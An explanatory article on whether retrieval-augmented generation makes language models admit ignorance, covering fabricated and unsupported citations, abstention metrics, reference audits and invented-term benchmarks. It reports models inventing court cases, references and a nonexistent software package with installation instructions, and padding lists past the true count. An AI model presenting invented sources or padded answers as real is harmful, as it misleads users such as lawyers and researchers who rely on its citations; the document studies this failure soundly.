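# Retrieval-augmented generation and invented examples: does access to sources make language models say they do not know?

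## The question and the two ways a model can answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question and passes both to a language model, which writes the answer. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. Without documents, it can produce fluent but false statements, including the names of papers, people and court cases that do not exist. Researchers usually call all such output "hallucination", and *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, gives reducing it as the original motive for the method. Many users also expect a system with sources to say so when the sources contain no answer, but a system can hallucinate less and still fail to do this.

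### A request for five cases

Suppose a lawyer asks for five court decisions holding that a commercial tenant may withhold rent while the building's only lift is out of order. The system can search a collection of decisions, and the collection holds two on that point. The lawyer might receive:

- the two decisions, with a statement that the search found no others;
- five decisions, three of which no court ever issued;
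- five real decisions, three of which concern something else, such as residential tenants or a failed boiler;
- no answer.

Fabrication is naming something that does not exist, such as a paper, a court case, a person or a web address. An unsupported claim is one whose cited source is real but does not support it. Invented court decisions are the notorious failure, but they are fairly easy to catch because anyone who looks them up finds nothing. To catch an unsupported claim, someone has to read the source. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 933 in which somebody cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. The tracker can list only errors that people noticed, so the true share of unsupported claims may well be higher.

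Some errors are only partly invented. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sorts legal citation errors into five categories, one of which combines the name of a real decision with the volume and page of another, so that the resulting citation matches no decision.

Even the honest response needs to be worded as "The search found two" rather than "There are only two," because a third decision could exist outside the collection. If the model's training text included that decision, the model could name it correctly without a retrieved document.

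### Answering from memory

In closed-book answering, the model has no access to search or documents. It answers from its parametric memory, which is whatever it can produce from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. It takes the question as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The model produces a case name the same way as any other phrase, and no step checks whether the case exists, so it may be invented. *LegalCiteBench* (2026), a test of legal citations, examines closed-book answering when a user asks directly for legal authorities. It treats incomplete or ineffective retrieval as another situation in which this failure can occur.

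### Answering with documents

A RAG system puts several steps between the question and the answer:

1. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts the decisions into passages and stores them in an index, a form that allows fast search.
2. The system turns the lawyer's request into a query.
3. A component called the retriever scores the passages against the query and ranks them.
4. The system takes the top few passages, often a fixed number *k*, and places their text in the model's input beside the question. This text is the context.
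5. The model generates an answer token by token, as it does in closed-book answering, only with a longer input.

The name dates from 2020, when Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built a system of this kind on Wikipedia. They split a copy of the encyclopedia from December 2018 into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and another did the same for the question. The inner product of the two vectors gave the passage its score. The generator was BART, a language model with about 400 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. It received the question joined to one passage at a time, and the system combined the results:

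p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the top *k* passages, so an answer scores well when highly ranked passages make it likely. A variant repeated the weighting at every token, which let one sentence draw on several passages. Training adjusted the question encoder and the generator together, using questions and their answers but no labels for which passages to retrieve.

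Many later systems are simpler. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) added text from an off-the-shelf retriever to the question. More elaborate "agentic" RAG systems plan and repeat searches before they answer. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a question about the specifications of the server used in "Project X". One search may return only the server's ID, which the system then has to look up in another database.

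Because the generator can run with or without documents, researchers can test the same model both ways. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions in three ways: from memory, with the court's own statute sections supplied, and with a search tool. The search tool raised the scores of 27 models and lowered those of six. The scores grade the whole legal answer, so they do not measure how much less the models invented.

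### What retrieval was expected to cure

Lewis and colleagues named three faults of models that rely on weights alone: their stored knowledge is hard to revise, it is hard to tell where their answers came from, and they may produce "hallucinations". In early tests on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the RAG system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for a closed-book model with 11 billion weights. Human evaluators also compared 452 pairs of quiz clues and judged the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the version from BART alone in 7.1%.

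Lewis and colleagues swapped the index to show how much the documents could change the output. They asked about 82 world leaders who had changed between 2016 and 2018. With the 2016 index, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly; with the 2018 index, it named only 12% of them. They had weaker evidence for their claim that RAG hallucinated less in free-form answers, because they judged the outputs qualitatively and did not count the inventions.

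### Less invention and more admission

Those results are relevant to the hope that sources reduce invention by supplying real examples. With two genuine decisions in the context, a model can copy their names and has less need to make any up. For the other three places on the lawyer's list, the context has nothing to copy, and the hope is that missing sources will prompt the model to say it does not know. A system could improve by filling two places with genuine cases and still invent the other three.

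Part of the reason is that the retriever ranks passages relative to one another, so it returns the ten closest in the index even if they are far from the question. The lawyer's two decisions may arrive with eight passages about rent, lifts and repairs. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example of a very relevant passage that lacks the answer. The question asks which laboratory's room 404 gave its number to the "Page Not Found" error, and the passage explains what a 404 error means without naming the laboratory.

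Lewis and colleagues considered the case where retrieval finds nothing useful. They tried adding an empty "null document" to the retrieved set, with three ways of scoring it, but dropped the idea because it did not improve performance. The null document would not obviously have produced an "I don't know", since the generator would still have written an answer from parametric memory.

The other part of a RAG system is the generator, which can output any sequence of tokens. The retrieved passages change the probabilities, but no later step compares the finished answer with the passages, so the generator can invent a court case. Older "extractive" systems select a span of text from a retrieved document, so they can pick the wrong span but cannot output a name that no document contains. A generator can also be right when no retrieved passage contains the answer. In such cases, Lewis and colleagues'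 system still answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly, where an extractive system would have scored zero.

One of their examples shows this mixture. Given the word "Hemingway", the system wrote a quiz clue naming *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*. It relied mostly on a different retrieved passage at the start of each title, but after the first token it weighted the passages more evenly. BART alone, given "The Sun", completed the title without any passage. The system had used the documents to start each title and parametric memory to finish it, correctly in this instance. A similar process can produce a misleading citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model might answer from parametric memory and then add a source that is merely plausible.

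Training did not teach the system to say it doesn't know, either. The question-answering examples paired each question with an answer, and exact-match scoring counts "I don't know" as a failure. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, the training labels did include "not enough info" beside "supports" and "refutes", and the system chose the right label 72.5% of the time. So a system with this design can say that it doesn't know if it is trained or asked to.

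Later experiments differ on how often models make that admission. Demir gave models passages from US court opinions in which a blank replaced the holding of a cited case, meaning the rule the court cited it for. The models chose among five candidate holdings or "none of these". In 1,670 items, Demir had swapped the correct holding for a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. Every candidate was a real holding, so the models could not invent one, but each wrong pick was in effect an unsupported claim. The models ran at low reasoning settings, which may have worsened their results.

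*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) found that models declined to answer far more often. It removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets and let search agents look for them. An agent using conventional search declined to answer in 77% of cases on average and gave a wrong, unsupported answer in 13%. An agent that searched by explicit combinations of words declined in 83% and gave a wrong, unsupported answer in 8%. The paper's explanation, which fits the point about ranking, is that repeated word searches with no results are a clearer sign that the information is missing than a list of loosely related passages.

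The experiment closest to the lawyer's request supplies the document directly, without a search. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to list items of a given kind from a document, such as the requests in an email. When the prompt stated no number, 34.5% of lists ran longer than the true count. Asking for "exactly" three or five items, when the document held fewer, raised that to 50.9%, and showing a minimum length in the output template raised it to 55.4%. Under the template, about 63% of the surplus entries were real text of the wrong kind, such as an email's sign-off listed as a request. Roughly 30% were invented, though the automatic matcher used to classify the entries was least reliable on invented ones.

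This evidence suggests that models given a document are more likely to pad their answers with off-point material than with invented examples. This may not hold for legal citations, and the study tested no closed commercial models. Most of the models could stop padding when told to. Adding a line that said fewer items would be enough removed the padding effect on average, but the share of true items the models missed rose from 17.0% to 24.3%.

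### Correct, wrong or abstain

Most experiments sort answers into three outcomes. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) uses the same grades. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) uses "correct", "hallucinate" and "abstain" for RAG systems. Its "hallucinate" label covers any incorrect answer, whether the model names a real judge who did not hear the case or invents one, so its hallucination rate does not measure fabrication alone.

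Joren and colleagues also say that, ideally, a model answers correctly when the context and its parametric memory together contain enough information, and otherwise abstains or asks for more. Abstention here means withholding an answer for lack of knowledge or evidence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it more widely, as any refusal to answer, but users learn nothing about what the system could find from a refusal made for policy or safety reasons. Over-refusal means abstaining on a question the system could have answered correctly.

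A model also needs a place in its output to say that it does not know. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models a customer-call record that read only "call audio not transcribed" and a form that required a representative quote from the customer. Any quote entered in that field is fabricated, and the form has no field for saying that no quote is available.

Coverage is the share of questions a system answers rather than abstains from, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. A system that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 48 right has coverage of 60% and selective accuracy of 80%. If it answered all 100 and got 60 right, it would give 12 more correct answers and 28 more wrong ones. Which result is better depends on the scoring rule and on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

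The lawyer's list does not fit neatly into these categories, because a single response can contain two correct cases, three wrong ones and no abstention. Barali and Paudel therefore distinguish padded lists, short lists that the model acknowledges are short, and short lists with no comment. They accept both kinds of short list as correct. The comment matters to the lawyer, because two decisions without one could mean either that the search found nothing more or that the model stopped writing. If the model also states that the search found no other decisions, the response is what Wen and colleagues call partial abstention, because it answers part of the request and says that the rest could not be answered.

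## How invented examples and references are counted

Suppose one of the decisions on the lawyer's list has the right name and the wrong year. Some researchers would count it as a hallucination and others would not, because they apply different tests to a reference. Four are in use:

1. Does the cited work exist?
2. Are its details right, such as the title, the authors, the year and the place of publication?
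3. Does it support the claim that cites it?
4. Is it relevant to what the user asked?

A reference can pass the third test and fail the fourth. A decision that allowed residential tenants to withhold rent supports a sentence saying so, but it is of little use to a lawyer whose client rents an office.

The hallucination rate reported for an answer depends on which errors are counted. In an answer with ten references, for example, one might name a work that does not exist, two might give the wrong authors for real works, two might be accurate but not support the claims beside them, and one might support its claim but be irrelevant to the question. Counting only nonexistent works gives a rate of 10%. Including references with wrong details raises it to 30%, adding those that do not support their claims raises it to 50%, and adding the irrelevant one raises it to 60%.

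Published definitions also separate the first two tests at different points. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, count only titles that do not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of papers from computational linguistics conferences, counts a reference if no such work turns up, or if a similar work turns up but at least two key details match no reliable source. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, counts any reference whose author list does not fit a verified record. Of these three, only *CiteAudit* would count a real title with one invented co-author as a hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, has the most cautious rule. It counts only references that repeated manual searches failed to find and that also contain verifiably fabricated information, so a missing author or venue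 is not enough.

### Searching for a work that may not exist

An existence check begins with software that splits each reference into fields such as title, authors and year. The software looks for the title in one or more bibliographic databases and scores how closely the best result matches. A common score uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another:

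similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer title

A 70-character title that differs from the nearest record by seven characters has a similarity of 0.9. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026), an open toolkit, and *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) both use 0.9 as their threshold. Xu and colleagues justified the choice by comparing references from published papers with references generated by language models. Only 0.4% of the published papers' references scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of the generated ones.

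The threshold allows small errors in spelling and typesetting, so it will also accept an invented title that differs from a real one by one short word. It can reject a real work if the title is heavily abbreviated. Xu and colleagues found a reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", which neither Google Scholar nor DBLP, a computer science database, could match. The paper existed under a much longer title that spelled the terms out.

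The choice of pass mark can affect the citation failure rate as much as the choice of model. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for scholarly references and scored each of the 69,557 citations out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year. The failure rate was 41.7% with a pass mark of 80 and 17.4% with a pass mark of 65. Lowering the mark cut the rate for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 from 56.8% to 22.8% and moved OpenAI's GPT-5-nano from second best to fifth.

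Naser reports the stricter figures as the main result, but the validation sample suggests that the more lenient ones are more accurate. A separate model with web search classified as genuine 71 of 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79, and eight of 75 that the software had classed as hallucinated. Under the scoring formula, a reference with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year gets 60 points and fails at either pass mark, although the work exists and a check of titles alone would accept it.

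Researchers also classify partial matches differently. In Naser's scheme, scores from 30 to 64 mark distorted or loosely copied versions of real works, which count as hallucinations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of AI survey papers, takes a similarity of 25% or more as a sign that the software misread the reference, and treats only lower scores as likely inventions. The two scores are not identical, but a half-matching title could count as an invention in Naser's scheme and as a parsing error in the audit. The audit also has a separate category for references whose DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, leads to a missing page.

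A title with no match may still belong to a real work. The default databases in *HalluCiteChecker* cover computational linguistics, computer science and the preprint server arXiv, so a real paper on nursing may well be missing from them. Old books, government reports and foreign-language journals often have no entry in any large index, which makes those gaps harder to fill.

Proving that a source does not exist requires a complete list of those that do. Xu and colleagues searched the full proceedings of a 2021 conference on operating systems for a paper called "Heimdallr", which a reference said had appeared there, and did not find it. There is no complete list of web addresses, but the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, can show that a dead address once worked.

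### Rare fabrications and false alarms

A checker that seldom makes mistakes can still raise mostly false alarms if fabricated references are rare. If 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated, a checker that catches 95% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 3% of real ones will flag, on average, 9.5 fabricated references and 29.7 real ones. That means 24% of its flags are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 were fabricated, as might happen when a model writes references from memory, the same checker would flag an average of 190 fabricated references and 24 real ones, and 89% of its flags would be correct.

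Anyone who reported the flags in the first case as fabrications would give a rate of 3.9% when the truth is 1%. A researcher who knows the checker's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The corrected rate here is (3.92 − 3) / (95 − 3), or 1%. When fabrications are rare, though, a small error in the checker's assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate substantially. If the checker flagged 3.5% of real references but the researcher believed it flagged 3%, the estimate would be about 1.5%.

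Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they used software to extract about 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at AI and security conferences. After they had filtered out text-recognition errors, the software flagged 2,530 citations as possibly invalid. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand and found 1,301 valid references, 490 references to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 (29%) invalid references. Of the invalid ones, 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details. The software had wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of all the citations, but about seven in ten of its flags were wrong.

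The team also checked 400 citations that had passed and found none invalid. This is weak evidence because fabrications are so rare. At 95% confidence, up to 0.75% of the passed citations, or about 16,000, could still be invalid.

Ready-made tools raise far more false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references from three documents. Their manual check had found problems in 33 of the references and none in the other 71.

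| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Almost a third of the references in this test had a problem, far more than in an ordinary paper. If only one in 100 did, about 2% of the references flagged by a tool with RefChecker's error rates would actually have a problem. The test was also small. Its 33 problems included mismatched authors and incorrect DOIs as well as works that nobody could find, so the table mixes the first two tests.

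Some evaluations cannot reveal false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports testing a checking tool on 100 citations, all confirmed hallucinations, so a tool that flagged every citation would have scored perfectly.

### Two audits of published papers

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of false alarms by not ruling on individual references. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections: the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. A first search of two large indexes matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched, and a second search with cleaned-up titles reduced that to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remainder in Google Scholar.

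Some of the references still unmatched after all this were ordinary mistakes or obscure works, which would also have gone unmatched before language models existed. Zhao and colleagues found that the unmatched rate had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they used that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. For example, if 0.6% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.0% had none in 2025, they would count 0.4% of the 2025 references. This resembles the correction above, with the false-flag rate taken from the older papers.

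By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in social science, law and the humanities. The 2025 total of 146,932 non-existent citations is partly a projection, because it assumes that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

Zhao and colleagues think the true number is very likely higher, since a real title with invented authors passes their check. But the baseline could also make the estimate too high. If authors in 2025 cited more reports, or more papers too new for the indexes, ordinary matching failures would also have risen and been counted as fabrications. However, the excess over the baseline was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and papers with stronger signs also had more unmatched references.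 Both patterns support a link with language models, but they don't show who or what invented any particular reference.

The second audit, a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026 and did judge references one by one. According to Badalova and Mayr, the audit began with 125.6 million references from about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and checked the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number. Software looked up each identifier and compared its record with the citation. A reference was suspect if the two disagreed and a search of major databases did not find the cited title. After screening by a language model and by people, 4,046 fabricated references remained, in 2,810 papers.

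In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese newspaper interview (林, 2026), Topaz said false alarms had been the greatest technical difficulty, because even a tiny error rate produces huge numbers of them across 97 million references. He put the final system's accuracy at 91%. If that means 91% of the 4,046 references on the final list were fabricated, about 360 were false alarms, or roughly four per million references checked. Practical Neurology notes that the validation estimated the share of flags that are correct (precision) but not the share of fabrications caught (recall), so the number of fabrications the audit missed is unknown.

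The Lancet audit by Topaz's team probably missed a great many invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 non-existent citations in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what the audit found in more than three years. The audit covered only the archive's open-access papers and could not examine invented references that lacked an identifier, so its total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate covers more kinds of reference but relies on the baseline.

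Topaz's team later applied a similar method to 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), their tool flagged 1,135 of 21.6 million references as fabricated. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed 85.8%, which would imply that about 970 of the 1,135 were fabricated.

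### Fabricated references in the databases

Once a paper with a fabricated reference is published, search engines and citation databases may create an entry for the nonexistent work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they could not link to any real publication, even though other papers already cited them.

Such entries affect their own method, because at the Google Scholar stage they accepted a title if the search returned a clearly matching record or consistent evidence that several papers had cited it. This rule makes sense for an old book that appears online only in other people's bibliographies, but it also means that a fabricated reference will pass once enough authors have copied it.

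Copying is common enough to matter. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, and 41.5% admitted pasting in formatted references without checking them. They also found 16 papers that cited a real paper on image recognition under the same wrong title. They traced the error to a probable source, the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews. Google Scholar listed 220 citations under the wrong title.

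Another reference, to a paper on detecting tampered computer chips, appeared in Google Scholar only as a citation entry. Its volume and page numbers did not match the journal's records, and Xu and colleagues found no copy of the paper. They counted it as untraceable but allowed that it might be an internal document closed to the public. A checker that accepted any Google Scholar entry would have counted it as real.

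As invented references accumulate in databases, a database check will catch a smaller share of them, and a later audit may report fewer fabrications partly for this reason. Checkers could miss fewer by requiring a publisher's record or the text of the work, but they would then wrongly flag more real works that are hard to find.

### Checking whether a source supports a claim

The third test requires judging whether a cited passage supports a claim, which a database lookup cannot do. Evaluators usually split an answer into small claims that can each be true or false, pair each claim with the passage it cites, and ask a person or a language model to judge each pair.

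How an answer is split into claims affects its error rate. The sentence "In 2014 the appeal court let an office tenant withhold half the rent because the lift had failed" contains five claims, about the year, the court, the type of tenant, the amount and the reason. If the court actually let the tenant withhold a quarter, one claim in five is wrong and the error rate is 20%. A grader who judges whole sentences would record 100%. An answer with many easy background facts will also have a lower error rate per claim than a short answer with the same mistake, although both would mislead a lawyer equally.

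Splitting sentences into separate claims can also introduce errors. The claim "the court let the tenant withhold rent" no longer identifies the court or the tenant when taken out of its sentence, and a grader may find support for it in the wrong court decision.

The judge's mistakes then distort the count in the same way as a database checker's. If 10% of claims are unsupported, and a model judge catches 80% of those but wrongly rejects 10% of the supported ones, the measured rate will be 17%. If these error rates are the same for every system, the ranking of systems might not change. But judges may be better at verifying close paraphrases than claims that draw on several passages, which would favor a system that copies its sources over one that combines them.

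There is some evidence that models can be poor judges even of whether a reference exists, which ought to be easier. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked them to judge each one. Average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model reached 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the online search they switched on through a third-party service may not have worked as it does in the vendors' own products. The result is still a good reason to compare a sample of any model judge's verdicts with those of people who have read the sources.

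### Hedges, abstentions and denominators

Graders also have to decide how to score a hedged answer such as "It may be the 2014 decision, but I cannot confirm that." They can mark the named decision right or wrong, or they can count the answer as an abstention. Suppose a system gets 50 of 100 questions right, gives 20 firm wrong answers, makes 20 hedged wrong guesses and abstains on the other 10. Its error rate is 40% if the hedged guesses count as answers and 20% if they count as abstentions.

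Partial answers are also hard to count. If the lawyer asked for five decisions and the model gave two genuine ones, an all-or-nothing grader may record a failure, while another may record an abstention and ignore the two correct cases. Grading each entry separately avoids both problems.

The error rate depends on whether it is calculated per citation or per paper. In the conference papers that Xu and colleagues examined, about 0.03% of all citations were invalid, but 1.07% of papers contained at least one invalid citation. Measured growth also depends on whether papers or references are counted. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the Lancet audit's finding that one in 2,828 papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, a tenfold rise. 林 gives the number of fabricated references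 per 10,000 papers, which rose more than twelvefold, from about 4 to 56.9. The second figure rose faster because the number of fabricated references per affected paper also increased.

A question-answering system's error rate can be calculated per claim, per answer or per question. Suppose a system receives 100 questions and answers 80 of them, making five claims in each answer. If 20 of its 400 claims are wrong, each in a different answer, its error rate is 5% per claim, 25% per answer and 20% per question.

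The per-question rate is the easiest measure to improve without improving the system. In the table below, the first system answers every question. The second is the same system with a random half of its answers replaced by "I don't know". The third answers only the ten questions that are easiest for it.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors per question | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
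| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Abstains at random on half | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20% | 40% |
| Answers only the ten easiest | 9 | 1 | 90 | 1% | 10% |

The second system halved its errors per question by withholding 50 answers, 30 of which were correct. Its errors per answer did not change, so selective accuracy would show no improvement. But selective accuracy alone would make the third system look excellent, even though it answers only 10% of the questions. Error rates should therefore be reported with the number of abstentions.

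### Questions about things the tester made up

Much of the difficulty with existence checks comes from searching for a work without knowing whether it exists. Testers can avoid this by inventing a court case, a disease or a scientist and asking a model to describe it. Because no correct description exists, they know without checking a database that a judge's name or a list of symptoms in the reply is fabricated. A grader only has to decide whether the model described the thing or said that it knew of no such thing.

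The tester still has to check that the invention does not happen to match something real, which is a risk with plausible names. The questions can also become less useful once they are published, because the invented names may turn up in search results or in the training text of later models, and a model may then recognise the test.

The error rate on questions about made-up things does not show how often a model invents things in ordinary use, since few users ask about a disease that somebody made up. Because every question has the same correct response, a system that always said it did not know would get full marks. Testers can prevent that by mixing in questions about real but equally obscure things.

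## How models without sources invent examples

When a lawyer asks a closed-book model for five decisions about lifts and rent, the model has had far more training on the form of the answer than on its content. Its training text contained a great many case names, so it can easily produce two parties, a "v", a year and a volume number. But perhaps only one or two documents, or none, recorded whether a tenant called Hartley ever sued a landlord over a lift.

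The form of a reference doesn't show whether it exists. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, describe references as arbitrary facts, meaning that no rule can settle whether a reference is real if the training text doesn't contain it. Sums are different, because anyone who can add can check a sum they have never seen.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 coding requests that no correct program could satisfy. Some asked for things that theory rules out, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Models with up to 7 billion parameters went along with 84% of those requests, and models with 80 billion or more went along with 32%. Other requests named software packages or features that don't exist, and for these the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. A larger model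 may have learned the theorem that makes a program impossible, but it can't use a theorem to work out that a package called "dotenv-vault-lite" doesn't exist. Sixteen of the 17 models went along with the request for that package, and the largest supplied installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip.

### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a minimum error rate on facts of this kind for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to answer users.

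Suppose the training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern someone whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody new, because frequent one-off mentions are a sign that many more people remain unmentioned. The base model has no information about the new person's birthday, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so it should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. These expected errors concern people the text left out, and the model may well remember those mentioned once.

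The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are one-offs, *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the bound is only about 8% for a million birthdays, because the third term is large, and about 18% for 100 million.

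The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*W*, it is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the source of the training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would have a large δ if the training text usually gave answers. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, a model could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities, so ordinary training should keep δ small.

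The proof treats the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and tests those labels on an equal mix of true statements and random errors. The model's error rate when it writes must be at least about twice its error rate as a classifier. When birthdays are missing from the training text, the model can't distinguish true dates from false ones, so it misclassifies many of them and must also write false dates.

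The bound rests on several assumptions:

- the training text contains no errors;
- each fact has one correct answer, which follows no pattern;
- there is only one way to word each fact;
- users ask about each subject as often as the training text does.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the text contains mistakes or words the same fact in several ways. Legal citations don't fully fit the second assumption, because volume numbers rise over the years and a model can learn that. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, describes a weaker condition that Kalai and Vempala also considered, under which an unseen statement's chance of being true may differ from the average by up to a fixed factor. The lawyer's request also has many acceptable answers, which makes it easier than a request for a birthday. But lawyers look up obscure points more often than ordinary text discusses them,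 which raises the error rate.

None of this gives a rate for the chat models people use, because their later training can make them less calibrated and more willing to abstain. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because a program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They say hallucination persists in chat models largely because tests give no credit for abstaining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

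### When the known items run out

Asking for a list makes the problem worse if the model runs out of true entries before it reaches the number requested. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Loops to Oops*, using open models that are now old and mostly small. They wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each and asked for 25 answers to each question. One prompt read "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1 for the model to continue from.

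The models almost always gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves. Ivgi and colleagues compared this order with random orderings and found that chance could not explain it for any combination of model and question set they tested. If lists of legal cases follow the same pattern, the lawyer has more reason to doubt the fifth case than the first.

Larger models gave more correct items, but once those ran out they invented more and repeated less. Training to follow instructions usually had the same effect, and so did choosing tokens more randomly. This could be worse for users, who can easily see that a list contains the same color nine times but have to check a new entry to find out that it is false.

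Ivgi and colleagues also replaced the subjects of real questions with made-up people, for example by requesting 25 manga by "Haru Tanemura". Every model in the Pythia family, whose members differ mainly in size, gave false answers. Invented items were about 15% of the output of models with under a billion weights and over 30% of the output of larger ones.

The prompts strongly encouraged the models to keep listing, because they stated a false total and had already started the list. Removing the number 25 did not solve the problem. As the size of the Pythia models increased, average repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7 and average inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Nearly all the instruction-trained models invented more when told to give only facts they were sure of and then stop. Barali and Paudel had more success with newer models, which mostly stopped padding their lists when told that fewer items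 would be enough. However, those models had a document to list from.

### Terms and events that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a larger and more recent test, uses only made-up subjects. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones. They made the terms by blending fragments of words and swapping the results into existing phrases, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made names of events, places and works by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase, which produced the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the "Battle for Wagner". They then searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded any terms or names that appeared there.

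The search makes it likely that the remaining names refer to nothing, though it can't rule out a name coined after the collection ended in 2023. Two human raters found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, but judged the invented events and works less specific.

Jung and Gonen asked models about invented terms and counted every response that did not abstain as a hallucination. Six widely used open models answered as if a term were real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Across all questions, hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table shows results for a sample of the terms.

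| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "Where was it discovered?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |

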